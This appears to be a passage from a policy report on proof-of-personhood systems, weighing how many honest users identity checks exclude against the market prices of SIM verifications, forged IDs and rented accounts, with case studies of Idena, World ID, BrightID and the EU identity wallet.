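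Participants also worried about people selling or sharing credentials. They suggested credentials that expire, random face or fingerprint checks, and a video call in which staff ask questions and have applicants pan the camera around the room to show that nobody is directing them. The video call might catch some credential renters, but it asks a lot of people who want to post anonymously and would exclude anyone without a good camera or a private room. Another participant, on the American west coast, said that travelling to have her irises scanned wasn't practical. Distance is a far worse obstacle in Mozambique and Guinea, where 52% of women without an ID say the registration centre is too far away.

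### Three million people

If a service with 100 million honest users requires a credential and 3% of them can't enrol, it shuts out 3 million people. The 3% is an assumption, but a plausible one. In the raw Findex data, 7.8% of respondents had no ID, and fingerprint readers in Jharkhand left an extra 2.4% of households with no rations in a given month.

It is better to compare the 3 million with the number of people the fake accounts would have harmed than with the number of fake accounts the rule would remove. Even if the rule removed 20 million accounts, that count could overstate the benefit, because one operator can own thousands of accounts and closing an account nobody ever saw helps no one.

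Consumer Reports' *Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% of 4,682 American adults surveyed had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, including those who later got it back. If the service's users were like them, about 17 million would have been victims at some point. To spare as many people as it shut out, the rule would have had to prevent 3 million of those losses, more than one in six. One website would struggle to do that, because the 17 million include people who were scammed by phone, by text message or on other sites.

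Comparing the number of people scammed with the number locked out assumes that the two harms are equally bad, which they usually aren't. Losing your savings is much worse than losing access to a dating site, so a site overrun by romance scammers might be right to lock some people out to reduce scams. For a service that people need in order to work or claim benefits, being locked out could be the greater harm, and 3% would be far too many people to exclude.

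A second way to enrol would shrink the 3 million. If 3% of people failed each method independently, only 0.09%, or 90,000 people, would fail both. But the failures are related, because somebody without a birth certificate often has no passport or driving licence either. If half of those who failed the first method also failed the second, 1.5 million would still be unable to enrol. Pairing a document with a biometric should do better than pairing two documents. DiResta recommends that no single document, body part or device be the only way to enrol. The drawback, as with several issuers, is that some people will enrol twice.

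The people who refuse to enrol could easily outnumber those who can't. If the service is a social network and DiResta's 25% holds, 75 million of its users wouldn't choose to use a credential. Many would enrol once the rule was compulsory, since people often accept things they tell pollsters they won't. But if two in three of them enrolled, 25 million would still leave, more than eight times the number who couldn't enrol.

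## Market prices for false, borrowed and rented identities

An honest person who dislikes an identity check can leave, but someone who wants thousands of fake accounts usually pays to get past it. Sellers offer nearly everything a check requires, including phone numbers, documents and people willing to take the check for someone else. Their prices are a good measure of how strong the check is.

A check deters people only if passing it costs more than the account is worth to them. Suppose a scammer expects to make $5 from each fake profile. A check that costs 10 cents to pass barely reduces the profit, but one that costs $8 makes the scam unprofitable. The scammer will pay for software or a stranger's time, whichever is cheaper, so the price of passing reflects every way around the check, including ways its designers never thought of.

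The cost of a fraudulent account depends on how often forgeries pass the check. If a forged driving licence costs $15 and the check catches 19 out of 20, a forger needs about 20 licences to open one account, at a total cost of about $300.

### Ten cents for an account on X

The best price data covers the weakest common check, a code that a platform texts to a new user's phone. Sellers run "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers, and sell access to the codes. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge track this market in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). They found 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and chose those that openly published both prices and stock. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a program records the price and number of verifications available for each platform in each country. At its launch in July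 2024, the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

The averages below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Cambridge analysis, published in *Science* in December 2025, covers four sellers' prices over the year to July 2025.

| Platform | World average | Country | Average across platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
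| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | United States | $0.26 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | Russia | $0.08 |

"The costs are absolutely trivial," Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post. One reason is that a single SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Dek says sellers recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the others.

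These are asking prices, and a purchase doesn't always produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one big seller worked 21% of the time and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. At 10 cents per attempt, including failures, a working account costs about 48 cents from the first seller and 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block, whereas numbers from physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

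The index also leaves out sellers who hide their prices behind a login, at least one of whom charged more. One of the four sellers rejects the researchers' description of a "grey market". It told The Jerusalem Post that it operates legally and serves testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data. Some buyers surely want only privacy, so the stock on offer doesn't show how many bots there will be.

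The researchers also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local one. Most readers wouldn't notice if a Facebook account posting about an American election had been registered in Russia.

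That explanation is persuasive. Platforms could also push prices up by tightening their checks before elections, but Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a company-wide crackdown should have raised prices on all three. The price data can't identify the buyers, who could be foreign governments, local parties or ordinary scammers. The rise is also small in dollars, since 15% of $1.02 adds only about $150 to the price of a thousand WhatsApp accounts.

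### Do ID rules make fake accounts expensive?

Dek and his colleagues attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. They think SIM regulation and enforced ID checks would raise the cost of fake accounts and help curb the market (Euronews, 2025). If they are right, identity checks on phone numbers also make it more expensive to abuse social media accounts.

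The comparison between countries is only weak evidence for this explanation. Britain has no compulsory SIM registration and its numbers are cheap, which fits. But at least 147 countries register prepaid SIM cards, so registration alone can't explain why numbers in Japan and Australia are so expensive. Russia and Indonesia also require SIM buyers to identify themselves, and their numbers are among the cheapest in the index. Japan and Australia may enforce their rules better, or the price of the SIM card may explain most of the difference. Two expensive countries are too few to tell which.

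Prices also vary widely between platforms within one country, under the same SIM rules. An American number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Roozenbeek suggests that WhatsApp vets new users more strictly. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. So a platform may be able to raise the price of fake accounts on its service far more than a new SIM law would.

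The index could also exaggerate differences between countries because it weights each price by the number of verifications in stock. Suppose a verification costs 10 cents for X and $1 for WhatsApp in two countries. If sellers in the first country stock 9,000 X verifications and 1,000 WhatsApp ones, its average is 19 cents. If sellers in the second stock 1,000 for X and 9,000 for WhatsApp, its average is 91 cents.

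Changes over time would be better evidence than differences between countries. Russia recently banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended Russian numbers. They kept selling other countries' numbers, including from inside Russia. SIM farm operators can also buy cards abroad. Police in Vilnius, Lithuania, suspect the organisers of one network of travelling around Europe to buy SIM cards in bulk from different operators, according to *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. One country's rule can therefore raise the price of that country's numbers without raising the price of a fake Facebook account. It should work better for apps that display the user's number.

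Mexico's new registration rule offers a cleaner test. Researchers could compare Mexican prices before and after January 2026 with prices in countries whose rules didn't change. They would have to allow for the loss of SMS-Activate, a big seller and one of the four in the index, which could have moved prices everywhere. It vanished on December 22, 2025, according to *The SMS-Activate Shutdown* by verifysms, a rival seller whose explanation for the disappearance deserves some suspicion. Researchers could also study Britain, which in April 2025 became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Police there were still breaking up farms in November 2026, according to *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026).

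### Fifty million accounts

In October 2025, officers in Latvia seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 working SIM cards in an operation called SIMCARTEL. The Latvian State Police estimate that the service running them had helped customers create about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* gives a figure of 49 million and reports that police also seized hundreds of thousands of further cards. It says the numbers were registered to people from over 80 countries. The registered names were not those of the customers using the numbers.

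Police have identified at least 3,200 victims in Latvia and Austria, who lost nearly €5 million. That is about 10 euro cents for each of the 50 million accounts the service created. The true figure must be higher, since other countries probably had victims and customers also used the accounts for other crimes, including extortion and migrant smuggling. But most of the accounts can't have earned much, and a business like this depends on accounts costing almost nothing.

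Accounts cost an attacker even less when several share one phone number. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a price per account overstates the attacker's costs in that case, using prices that other researchers collected in 2013 and 2014 for phone-verified Google accounts. A single verification code cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could support at least five accounts, which is at most 8.4 cents each. With about half a cent per account for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, 60 accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes and $5.38 with shared SIM cards. If each SIM card costs only 14 cents, the total falls to $2.02, less than a quarter of the $8.74 that a defender would expect from pricing each account separately.

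In the same model, limiting accounts per phone number hurts honest users less than raising the price of a code. If a single code costs a cent more, an honest person who needs one account pays the extra cent, while the attacker, who buys SIM cards, pays nothing extra. If the platform limits each number to three accounts, the attacker's bill at the higher SIM price goes back up to $8.74 and the honest person pays the same as before. The model ignores families who share one phone, who might suffer under the limit. The comparison is a good argument for Adler and colleagues' proposed limit on accounts per credential, which would work the same way.

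Loosening a limit can make an attack cheaper. Tor, the anonymous browsing network, relies on volunteer servers called relays. In 2023 it raised the number of relays allowed at one internet address from two to eight. An attacker trying to make up a quarter of one important class of relays would then have needed 118 addresses instead of 469. In Maleki and colleagues' model, the total cost of the attack fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of addresses relative to the cost of running a relay. The model uses real inputs, but nobody observed such an attack.

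### Nine dollars for a driving licence

A site called VerifTools sold counterfeit IDs for all 50 US states, and for other countries, from $9, according to The Hacker News (2025). The FBI began investigating after finding that criminals were using stolen identities to get into cryptocurrency accounts. Agents bought fake New Mexico driving licences from the site, and the US Department of Justice linked it to about $6.4 million in criminal proceeds. If all of that money came from selling documents, the site sold at most about 710,000 of them, since $9 was the lowest price.

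OnlyFake, a rival that advertised its use of AI, charged $15 for a fake ID, with discounts for packages of up to 1,000, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. It sold American documents and passports from about 56 other countries, and buyers could choose an image that looked like a scan or a photograph (Truță, 2026, *Creator of 'OnlyFake' Pleads Guilty in $1.2 Million Digital ID Fraud Scheme*). 404 Media used one of its fake IDs to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. This single success shows that the check could fail, but not how often.

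OnlyFake advertised generators that could make up to 20,000 documents a day. According to the US Department of Justice, the site produced more than 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, and its owner pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. At $15 each, that sum would have paid for 80,000 documents, so either the site sold many more than prosecutors counted or the average price was much higher than $15.

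AI has probably done more to lower the skill needed than to raise the number of fakes. An Indianapolis man made over 30,000 fake physical licences in four years, according to the IRS's *Indy man sentenced to 3 years probation* (2025). Some buyers want a single fake document so they can earn a living. A Californian, for example, admitted possessing equipment for making IDs for delivery drivers (US Department of Justice, *California man pleads guilty to making fake id's for delivery drivers*). Someone whose income depends on an account would pay far more than $15, so no realistic price for a forgery would deter them.

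An attacker facing an issuer that reads passport chips needs a genuine document, and usually the cooperation of its owner.

### Faces, bank accounts and followers

Many remote checks also ask for a live selfie that matches the document, and criminals use deepfakes to get past this. The software costs a lot to build but very little to reuse, so, as with the shared SIM card, the cost per account falls as the number of accounts grows. Comparing each new face with those already enrolled doesn't help much if the attacker can invent a new face every time. An issuer that scans people in person avoids this problem, because each enrolment requires another person to be present.

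A bank account that has passed KYC should cost more than a forged licence, because the person who lends it risks a criminal record and losing access to banking. But a fraudster can also afford to pay more for it. If the student who received the retired teacher's £20,000 kept 10% of it, the fraudster would have paid £2,000 for the account and had £18,000 left.

Someone who rents out an anonymous credential takes neither of the student's risks, so the price should be much lower. Press reports in 2023 said people in China were buying World IDs for about $30 or less from people in poorer countries who had scanned their irises to get them. The scans had worked as designed, since each ID was issued to a different person.

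Buying an established account also avoids the sign-up check. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of a new verification. Buyers mostly pay for followers and history. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts the researchers identified as fraudulent. If proof of personhood made new accounts harder to get, old ones would presumably become more valuable, unless platforms also asked existing users for proof.

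Asking prices for online accounts can be far higher than sale prices. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts listed on one marketplace for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730. The accounts that sold may have been the less valuable ones, and many deals happen in private.

### The cost of ten thousand accounts

Proof of personhood is supposed to force an attacker to find a real person for every account. Participants in Idena, whose members prove they are human in live online sessions, earned about $2 to $14 per session, which gives a rough idea of the pay people accept for this. *SoK* (2023), an academic analysis of identity checks on social media, estimates a much higher $1,000 per verification for people who go to a verification point in person, based on average American pay. The table assumes one account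 per person and no failed attempts.

| What each account needs | Price each | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A text-message code for X | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| A text-message code for WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| A forged document | $9 to $15 | $90,000 to $150,000 |
| A person paid at Idena's rates | $2 to $14 | $20,000 to $140,000 every one to three weeks |
| A person paid at *SoK*'s rate | $1,000 | $10 million per check |

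Surprisingly, a real person can cost less than a fake licence, at least for the first session (fourth line). But the licence is bought once, while the person has to come back and be paid again. Over a year, 10,000 people would cost about $350,000 at the lowest rate and longest interval, and about $7.3 million at the highest rate with weekly sessions.

Idena's rates are a better guide than *SoK*'s for an online credential that anyone in the world can get, because an attacker will recruit wherever people accept the least money. An issuer that enrols only residents of Japan, in person, could expect prices closer to *SoK*'s higher figure. Both figures are uncertain. Idena's describe what people earned in a small system, and an attacker who needs 10,000 helpers at once may run out of people willing to work for so little, or one of the helpers may tell a journalist.

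A price of $2 to $14 per session would badly damage the trade in fake likes and comments. COTSI reports that €10, roughly the same in dollars, buys 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At 5 cents a comment, an account that cost 10 cents pays for itself with its second comment. An account that costs $2 to $14 per session would have to post 40 to 280 comments, or give 2,000 to 14,000 likes, in each session to break even. An AI agent can easily do that, but the platform can more easily spot an account that busy. Fake comments would become more expensive, and likes at a tenth of a cent would probably disappear.

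Proof of personhood would also have ended the SIMCARTEL business in its existing form. Fifty million accounts at $2 each would have cost $100 million, twenty times the losses that police have found. But scammers don't need 50 million accounts to defraud 3,200 people. The Austrian victims lost about €2,600 each on average, so paying $14 for one verified account per victim would be a small expense. Proof of personhood would stop scams that rely on contacting enormous numbers of people, but not those that spend time on each victim.

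Political manipulation is harder to deter by making fake accounts more expensive. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations. At 10 cents each, verifying them would have cost $114. With a paid person behind every account, the network would cost $2,280 to $15,960 per session, or about $40,000 to $830,000 a year. That would rule out a bored individual and most small companies, but a government could easily afford it. The 52 planted answers that could have flipped Westwood's election polls would take 52 people and cost $728 even at the highest rate.

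Repeated sessions don't protect an online vote that happens only once. If a proposal is trailing by 5,000 votes, an attacker could hire enough people to close the gap for a one-time cost of $10,000 to $70,000. Anyone trying to influence the name of a park is unlikely to spend that much, but a developer with millions at stake in a planning consultation might.

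## Records of personhood systems in use

A few systems already try to give each person exactly one account. They enrol people using puzzles, body scans, vouches from existing members or government ID. One of them has a detailed post-mortem, but for most of the others, the public record is mainly a user count from the company that runs the system.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

*Compressed to 0*, a post-mortem by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena is a blockchain, a shared record that its members' own computers keep. Its founders wanted every person to have one account, one vote and an equal share of the new coins. Nikulin is a founder, and both he and Berman own Idena coins, so they had reason to judge it more kindly than they did.

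A newcomer needed an invitation and then had to pass a series of "validation ceremonies", held every one to three weeks at the same moment worldwide. Participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other participants. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two different orders, and the participant had to pick the order that told a story.

Idena limited people to one account by holding its test everywhere at once, as at a pseudonym party. Ohlhaver and her co-authors think a very quick person might manage two accounts, or rarely three, though this estimate is anecdotal. The puzzles also kept bots out for the whole period, but they would be a much weaker barrier against today's AI agents. Idena therefore came close to one account per person without documents, biometrics or a central issuer.

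Idena's designers also tried to deter people from selling their accounts. A secret key controlled each account, and the network locked 20% of everything the account earned. Anyone with the key could withdraw the locked coins, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. If Alice sells an account with $50 locked inside, she still knows the key, so she can take the $50 a minute later and leave the buyer with an unverified account. Buyers can foresee this, so they don't buy. They would also have had to pass a new ceremony every few weeks. These measures worked, and selling accounts outright never became Idena's main problem.

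### Paying people to be people

Signs of account renting appeared in 2020, when the network's public records began to show groups of accounts sending their coins to one address at the same moment. This suggested that somebody held all of their keys. That December, a Russian operator told the founders about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. Members received local currency for taking part in the ceremonies or recruiting others.

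Some operators handed out altered copies of Idena's software that hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. One programmer's note on these changes mentions removing "dangerous buttons". The changes defeated the safeguard against selling, because the locked coins deter a buyer only if the seller still has the key, and these participants had never seen theirs.

An account usually earned $2 to $14 per session for about half an hour's work. The median wage was about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, two countries where the researchers confirmed such operations. Paying 500 Russians the median wage would have cost an operator $545 per session, and their accounts would have brought in $1,000 at $2 each or $7,000 at $14 each. The operator also had to run the computers and wait for the locked fifth of the coins, but would have made a profit even at $2 per account. A video from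 an Egyptian operator shows children taking part, and it's unclear whether anyone paid them or they thought it was a game.

The founders first put watermarks on the puzzle pages to warn participants, but this did very little. In March 2021 they tried to make the pools public by letting accounts join a declared pool. Members could share one computer, which was cheaper, but the whole pool got only one vote. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while those in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

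| In May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| The 23 largest operators (part of the row above) | At least 40% | 48% | Under 2.4% |
| The three largest of those | 19% | 24% | Under 2.4% |

To identify the operators behind the pools, the researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Coins moved between some of these pools, which suggested that they shared an owner, so the researchers counted 23 operators. These operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, which had peaked a few weeks earlier at 15,778 accounts.

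The last column of the table shows the one success, in which independent members kept control of the voting and used it to change the reward system. This worked only because the operators wanted money more than votes and were willing to declare their pools to save on computers. Anyone trying to win a vote would avoid the rule by keeping the accounts separate.

### People who act like bots

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resistance to Sybil attacks. A system has *de jure* resistance if it filters out bots, so that each account belongs to a different person. It has *de facto* resistance if it also filters out people who follow one operator's instructions like programmable bots. Idena had only *de jure* resistance. The researchers doubt that any computation can separate paid obedience from ordinary collusion, because both happen away from the network.

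All 31 pools showed signs that someone other than the participant was using the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once and coins going to the operator before the operator had done anything to earn them. These signs don't prove that the participants were puppets, because a group of friends who let one member handle everything would produce similar records. Operators told the founders that they offered a service, and that some participants who had learned how the system worked came back to them anyway.

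The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is largely circumstantial. Nobody advertised a key-keeping service, nobody sued and, as far as the researchers know, no participant complained on the forums of going unpaid. Operators controlling about 14% of accounts admitted paying people, but the rest of the 40% figure for puppets is inferred.

Whether the participants felt exploited or were glad of the money hardly matters to a website that wants to count people, because in either case 23 operators could decide what 40% of the accounts did.

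At Idena, account renting grew after the designers had made selling accounts unattractive, and this order of events may be the most useful part of the record. Ohlhaver and her co-authors conclude that a market in sold accounts is a sign of weak protection, and that cheats turn to renting next. World IDs were on sale in 2023.

### From an eye to a World ID

World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is the largest personhood system. Tools for Humanity develops it. Enrolment involves a machine about the size of a football, called the Orb, and goes roughly like this:

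1. **Photograph.** The Orb photographs the person's face and irises. Thermal, infrared and 3D sensors look for signs of a fake, such as a picture of an eye.
2. **Encode.** Software turns the iris image into an iris code, a long string of digits that describes its texture.
3. **Split.** The code goes to the user's phone, which sends encrypted fragments to computers run by separate organisations.
4. **Compare.** Those computers work together to check the code against all earlier ones. They return only "match" or "no match".
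5. **Issue.** If there is no match, the person gets a World ID. The Orb deletes the images, and the phone keeps an encrypted copy, according to Tools for Humanity.

The third and fourth steps use secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate something together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose the iris code is 4, and every sum is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23. The phone picks a random slope, 9. It sends 4 + 9 = 13 to the first computer and 4 + 2 × 9 = 22 to the second. For the third, 4 + 3 × 9 = 31, so it sends the remainder, 8. The first computer can't work out anything about the code from 13, because every possible code gives 13 with some slope.

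The computers can still do arithmetic on the fragments. Suppose the code already on file is 6, split with a slope of 2 into 8, 10 and 12. The first computer adds its two fragments and gets 21. The second gets 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. From 21 and 9 they can recover the total, 10, without either having seen the 4 or the 6. Comparing real iris codes takes a great many such sums and products.

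The protection depends on the operators not colluding. In the example, if the first two computers pooled 13 and 22, they could subtract to find the slope and work back to 4. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators as Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and research groups at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs one of the computers.

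World checked for duplicates with an older system until 2024, when the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the iris codes to split storage and deleted the old codes. Later that year, Least Authority's *World*, a security audit notice, recorded a change from two computers to three.

Outside auditors have found flaws, and Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists one under the title "Missing Range Check on Slope Allows Multiple Sign-Ups". The slope is probably the random number used in the splitting step. The fragments arrive through the user's phone, so the system needs proof that the phone split the real code correctly. A gap in that proof could let somebody enrol twice with the same eyes. Audits are meant to find such bugs, so the discovery is a good sign, but it also shows that the credential limit can depend on one line of software as much as on the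 camera.

World has no central database of people, as its supporters often say, in the sense that no single computer holds a readable list. But together its computers can check whether an eye has enrolled before, which they must do to limit each person to one enrolment. Deleting people's codes, as several regulators have ordered World to do, also removes the system's record that they enrolled, so they could presumably enrol again.

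Speed also limits how many people World can enroll. Biometric Update reports that the system can make 50 million comparisons a second. At that rate, it can check at most 240,000 newcomers a day against the 18 million people already enrolled. With a billion enrolled, the same hardware could check only about 4,300 a day, so World would have to buy far more of it.

Since April 2026, a World ID has been tied to an account rather than a single device, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. People can use it on several devices, change its keys and recover it if they lose a phone. Recovery ought to make buying an ID outright riskier, because the seller might reclaim it later. If Idena is any guide, buyers will start renting IDs instead.

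### Counting IDs and counting people

In April 2025, the X account of World's blockchain announced 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of the holders had been to an Orb. The other 13.75 million had an unverified ID, which anyone could get without showing that they were human or that they didn't already have one.

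The latest total is 17.9 million, from Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Axios says these people have signed up, while World calls them "verified humans". Based on a comparison with earlier figures, they have almost certainly visited an Orb. The table shows what is known about where users live.

| Place | People enrolled | Date | Origin of the figure |
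|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 17.9 million | April 2026 | The company |
| Thailand | About 1.2 million | November 2025 | Reports of a regulator's order |
| North America | About 1.1 million | March 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Argentina | 500,000 | January 2024 | The company |
| Kenya | Over 300,000 | May 2025 | Reports of a court order |

The Argentine figure comes from Biometric Update's *Worldcoin reaches 500K Argentinians with digital ID verified at an Orb*, and the Thai and Kenyan figures come from the blog of Proof of Talk, a conference organiser. Fortune (2025) reports users in other countries, including Mexico, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Portugal. Nobody has independently audited any of these totals, and Proof of Talk found no audited count for any of the several personhood systems it looked at.

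Fortune put World's worldwide total at about 13 million people in June 2025, so World had gained nearly 5 million in ten months. At that pace, it would take more than 160 years to reach its goal of a billion.

Humanity Protocol, a rival that scans palms, had a much wider gap between IDs and people. By its founder's admission, it had verified only about one million of its nine million ID holders. The company's timeline largely explains the gap. People on its trial network first reserved a Human ID and only later scanned a palm. It had more than six million IDs before palm scanning began, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol prepares to launch palm biometrics for proof of personhood*. The prospect of receiving cryptocurrency for signing up also gave people a reason to reserve as many IDs as they could.

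Humanity Protocol has since given up on proof of personhood and now sells credentials that prove facts such as age or residency, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*. Before that, it ran a stunt to show why dating apps need verification. Four AI-run profiles on Tinder attracted 296 matches in two months, and 40 people turned up for dates with people who didn't exist. The stunt illustrated the problem vividly but was a poor demonstration of the solution, because four employees could have verified the profiles with their own palms and still had AI write the messages.

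### Badges for Zoom calls

In 2026, World tried to persuade other companies to use its IDs. In April it announced projects with Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck, some of which involved AI agents. It also launched a kit for reserving concert tickets for verified humans. Tinder was extending a pilot from Japan to the United States, DocuSign was testing the ID on signatures, and VanEck was testing an Orb in its office.

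These companies require different levels of proof. A World ID check can involve a selfie, a government document or a visit to an Orb, and Axios reports that each company chooses which level it requires. A selfie is much weaker evidence than an iris scan that somebody hasn't already registered, because face recognition is bad at finding duplicates in large databases. So "verified with World ID" can mean anything from a selfie to an iris check against 18 million people.

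The Zoom feature went on general sale to business customers in October. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), software compares the signed face photograph taken by the Orb and stored on the user's phone, a live selfie, and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video tile. World's advertising refers to an employee of the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which everybody else was a deepfake.

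The badge would probably have helped at Arup. A fraudster using a deepfake of the finance director would fail the match, because the Orb would have photographed a different face. He could still get a badge with his own face, but then the employee would see a stranger. This protection depends on colleagues knowing each other's faces, so it would be much weaker on a call between people who have never met. The three-way match also doesn't check the name shown on the video tile, so Jeff John Roberts of Fortune goes too far in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) when he says the badge shows that people are who they claim to be.

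One check keeps the badge on a Zoom account active for 24 hours, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Unless the software repeats the match, someone who took over the account on the second day would also have the badge.

The video call check also differs considerably from the anonymous credential that Adler and colleagues propose, because everybody on the call can see the person's face and usually their name, and the person's employer has arranged the check. The Orb adds a trustworthy photograph to compare with the face on the call. A company that has already photographed its staff for office passes could do something similar without scanning irises.

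World announced the Zoom feature as part of a package for banks, but no bank appeared among the customers. The first partners were investment firms and smaller technology companies, and some of them have a stake in World's success. Torpey reports that Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera Capital, or funds they led, had bought World's cryptocurrency in sales worth $135 million and $52.5 million. Their use of the product is therefore weak evidence that it's good.

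The launch reports by Axios, Torpey and Roberts give no figures for scams stopped, fake profiles removed or tickets kept from scalpers. Tinder is in the best position to produce one because it ran the check in Japan first, so it could compare complaints about fake profiles there with those in similar countries, before and after the check began. Until a partner publishes similar data, the argument that World reduces abuse is based on how the system is expected to work.

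### Being vouched for

Some systems rely on people vouching for each other instead of on an Orb or a passport. To join Proof of Humanity, a blockchain-based register, newcomers post a video of themselves and put down a deposit, and an existing member must vouch for them. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the application. If an online court called Kleros upholds the challenge, the challenger takes the deposit. Otherwise the newcomer gets it back and starts receiving coins.

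Proof of Humanity pays people to find fake profiles, which works only if they can spot one. They judge a video, which was reasonable before AI could generate a convincing one. The process also does nothing about a real person who enrols for somebody else. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a Kleros case over this "sock puppeteering", and describe both Proof of Humanity and World as "riddled with exploits".

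BrightID tries to replace individual judgments with software that analyzes a map of users' connections to people they know. An attacker can create 1,000 accounts and connect them all to each other, but few real people will connect to them, so the fakes form a cluster with few links to the rest of the map. The software gives such clusters little or no credit. The number of fakes that get in should therefore depend on how many real people the attacker can fool or pay, not on how many accounts the attacker makes.

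Some honest people look just like an attacker's fake accounts on a map of who knows whom. If 200 people in a remote village all know one another but only two of them know anybody outside, they appear as a dense cluster connected to everyone else through those two people. A rule strict enough to exclude the fakes will exclude the village too. BrightID has offered newcomers video calls with a host who can connect them to the network, but a host who has never met them can only confirm that a person is on the call.

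Idena paid its members for vouching. They earned extra coins when a newcomer they had invited passed the test, which rewarded them for inviting anyone at all. Proof of Talk argues more generally that "a vouch that can be given can be sold", and adds that the method itself disadvantages people with few contacts, even when nobody makes a mistake.

Few measurements exist for systems other than Idena. In 2024, Ohlhaver and her co-authors described their study as the first empirical analysis of any proof-of-personhood protocol. The weaknesses of BrightID and Proof of Humanity are clear in principle, but we mostly don't know how many fakes each has let in or how many honest newcomers gave up.

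The First Person Project, the newest of these efforts, requires people to vouch for less. It uses the relationship credentials that Choudhuri and colleagues later formalised. In an example from Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof-of-personhood*, Alice signs a statement that she knows Bob, in a certain capacity and at a certain time. She doesn't vouch for his whole identity or claim that he has no other accounts. The project's backers reject World's approach because they think nobody could guarantee that a global biometric database would never be abused. In mid-2025 they were still setting up the organisations to run the project and writing its rules, so there is no record of attacks or exclusions to examine yet.

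### Wallets from the state

Governments are better placed than any start-up to enforce a limit of one per person because they already know who their citizens are, but it is unclear whether they will also keep those citizens anonymous. By the end of 2026, every EU member state is supposed to offer its citizens a Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials. Businesses that must by law identify their customers will have to accept it. Biometric Update reported that the European Commission doubted that every state would launch in time. In July 2026 Britain scrapped its own digital ID, which would have cost £1.8 billion over three years, after nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it, according to press reports relayed by Proof of Talk.

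The EU wallet lets people show some details and hide others. In outline, the state scrambles each detail separately and signs the whole set. To prove her age, a user reveals her date of birth or an "over 18" entry, along with the state's signature, and leaves the rest scrambled. But the signature is a long, unique number, so if she shows the same one to a forum and a shop, they can compare records and learn that she uses both.

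The usual remedy is for the state to give Alice a batch of copies, each with a different signature, and for her phone to use each copy once. The forum and the shop then have nothing in common to compare. But the state could keep a list of Alice's signatures and use it to identify her if a website passed one back. Adler and colleagues' definition of unlinkability requires that she stay hidden even then.

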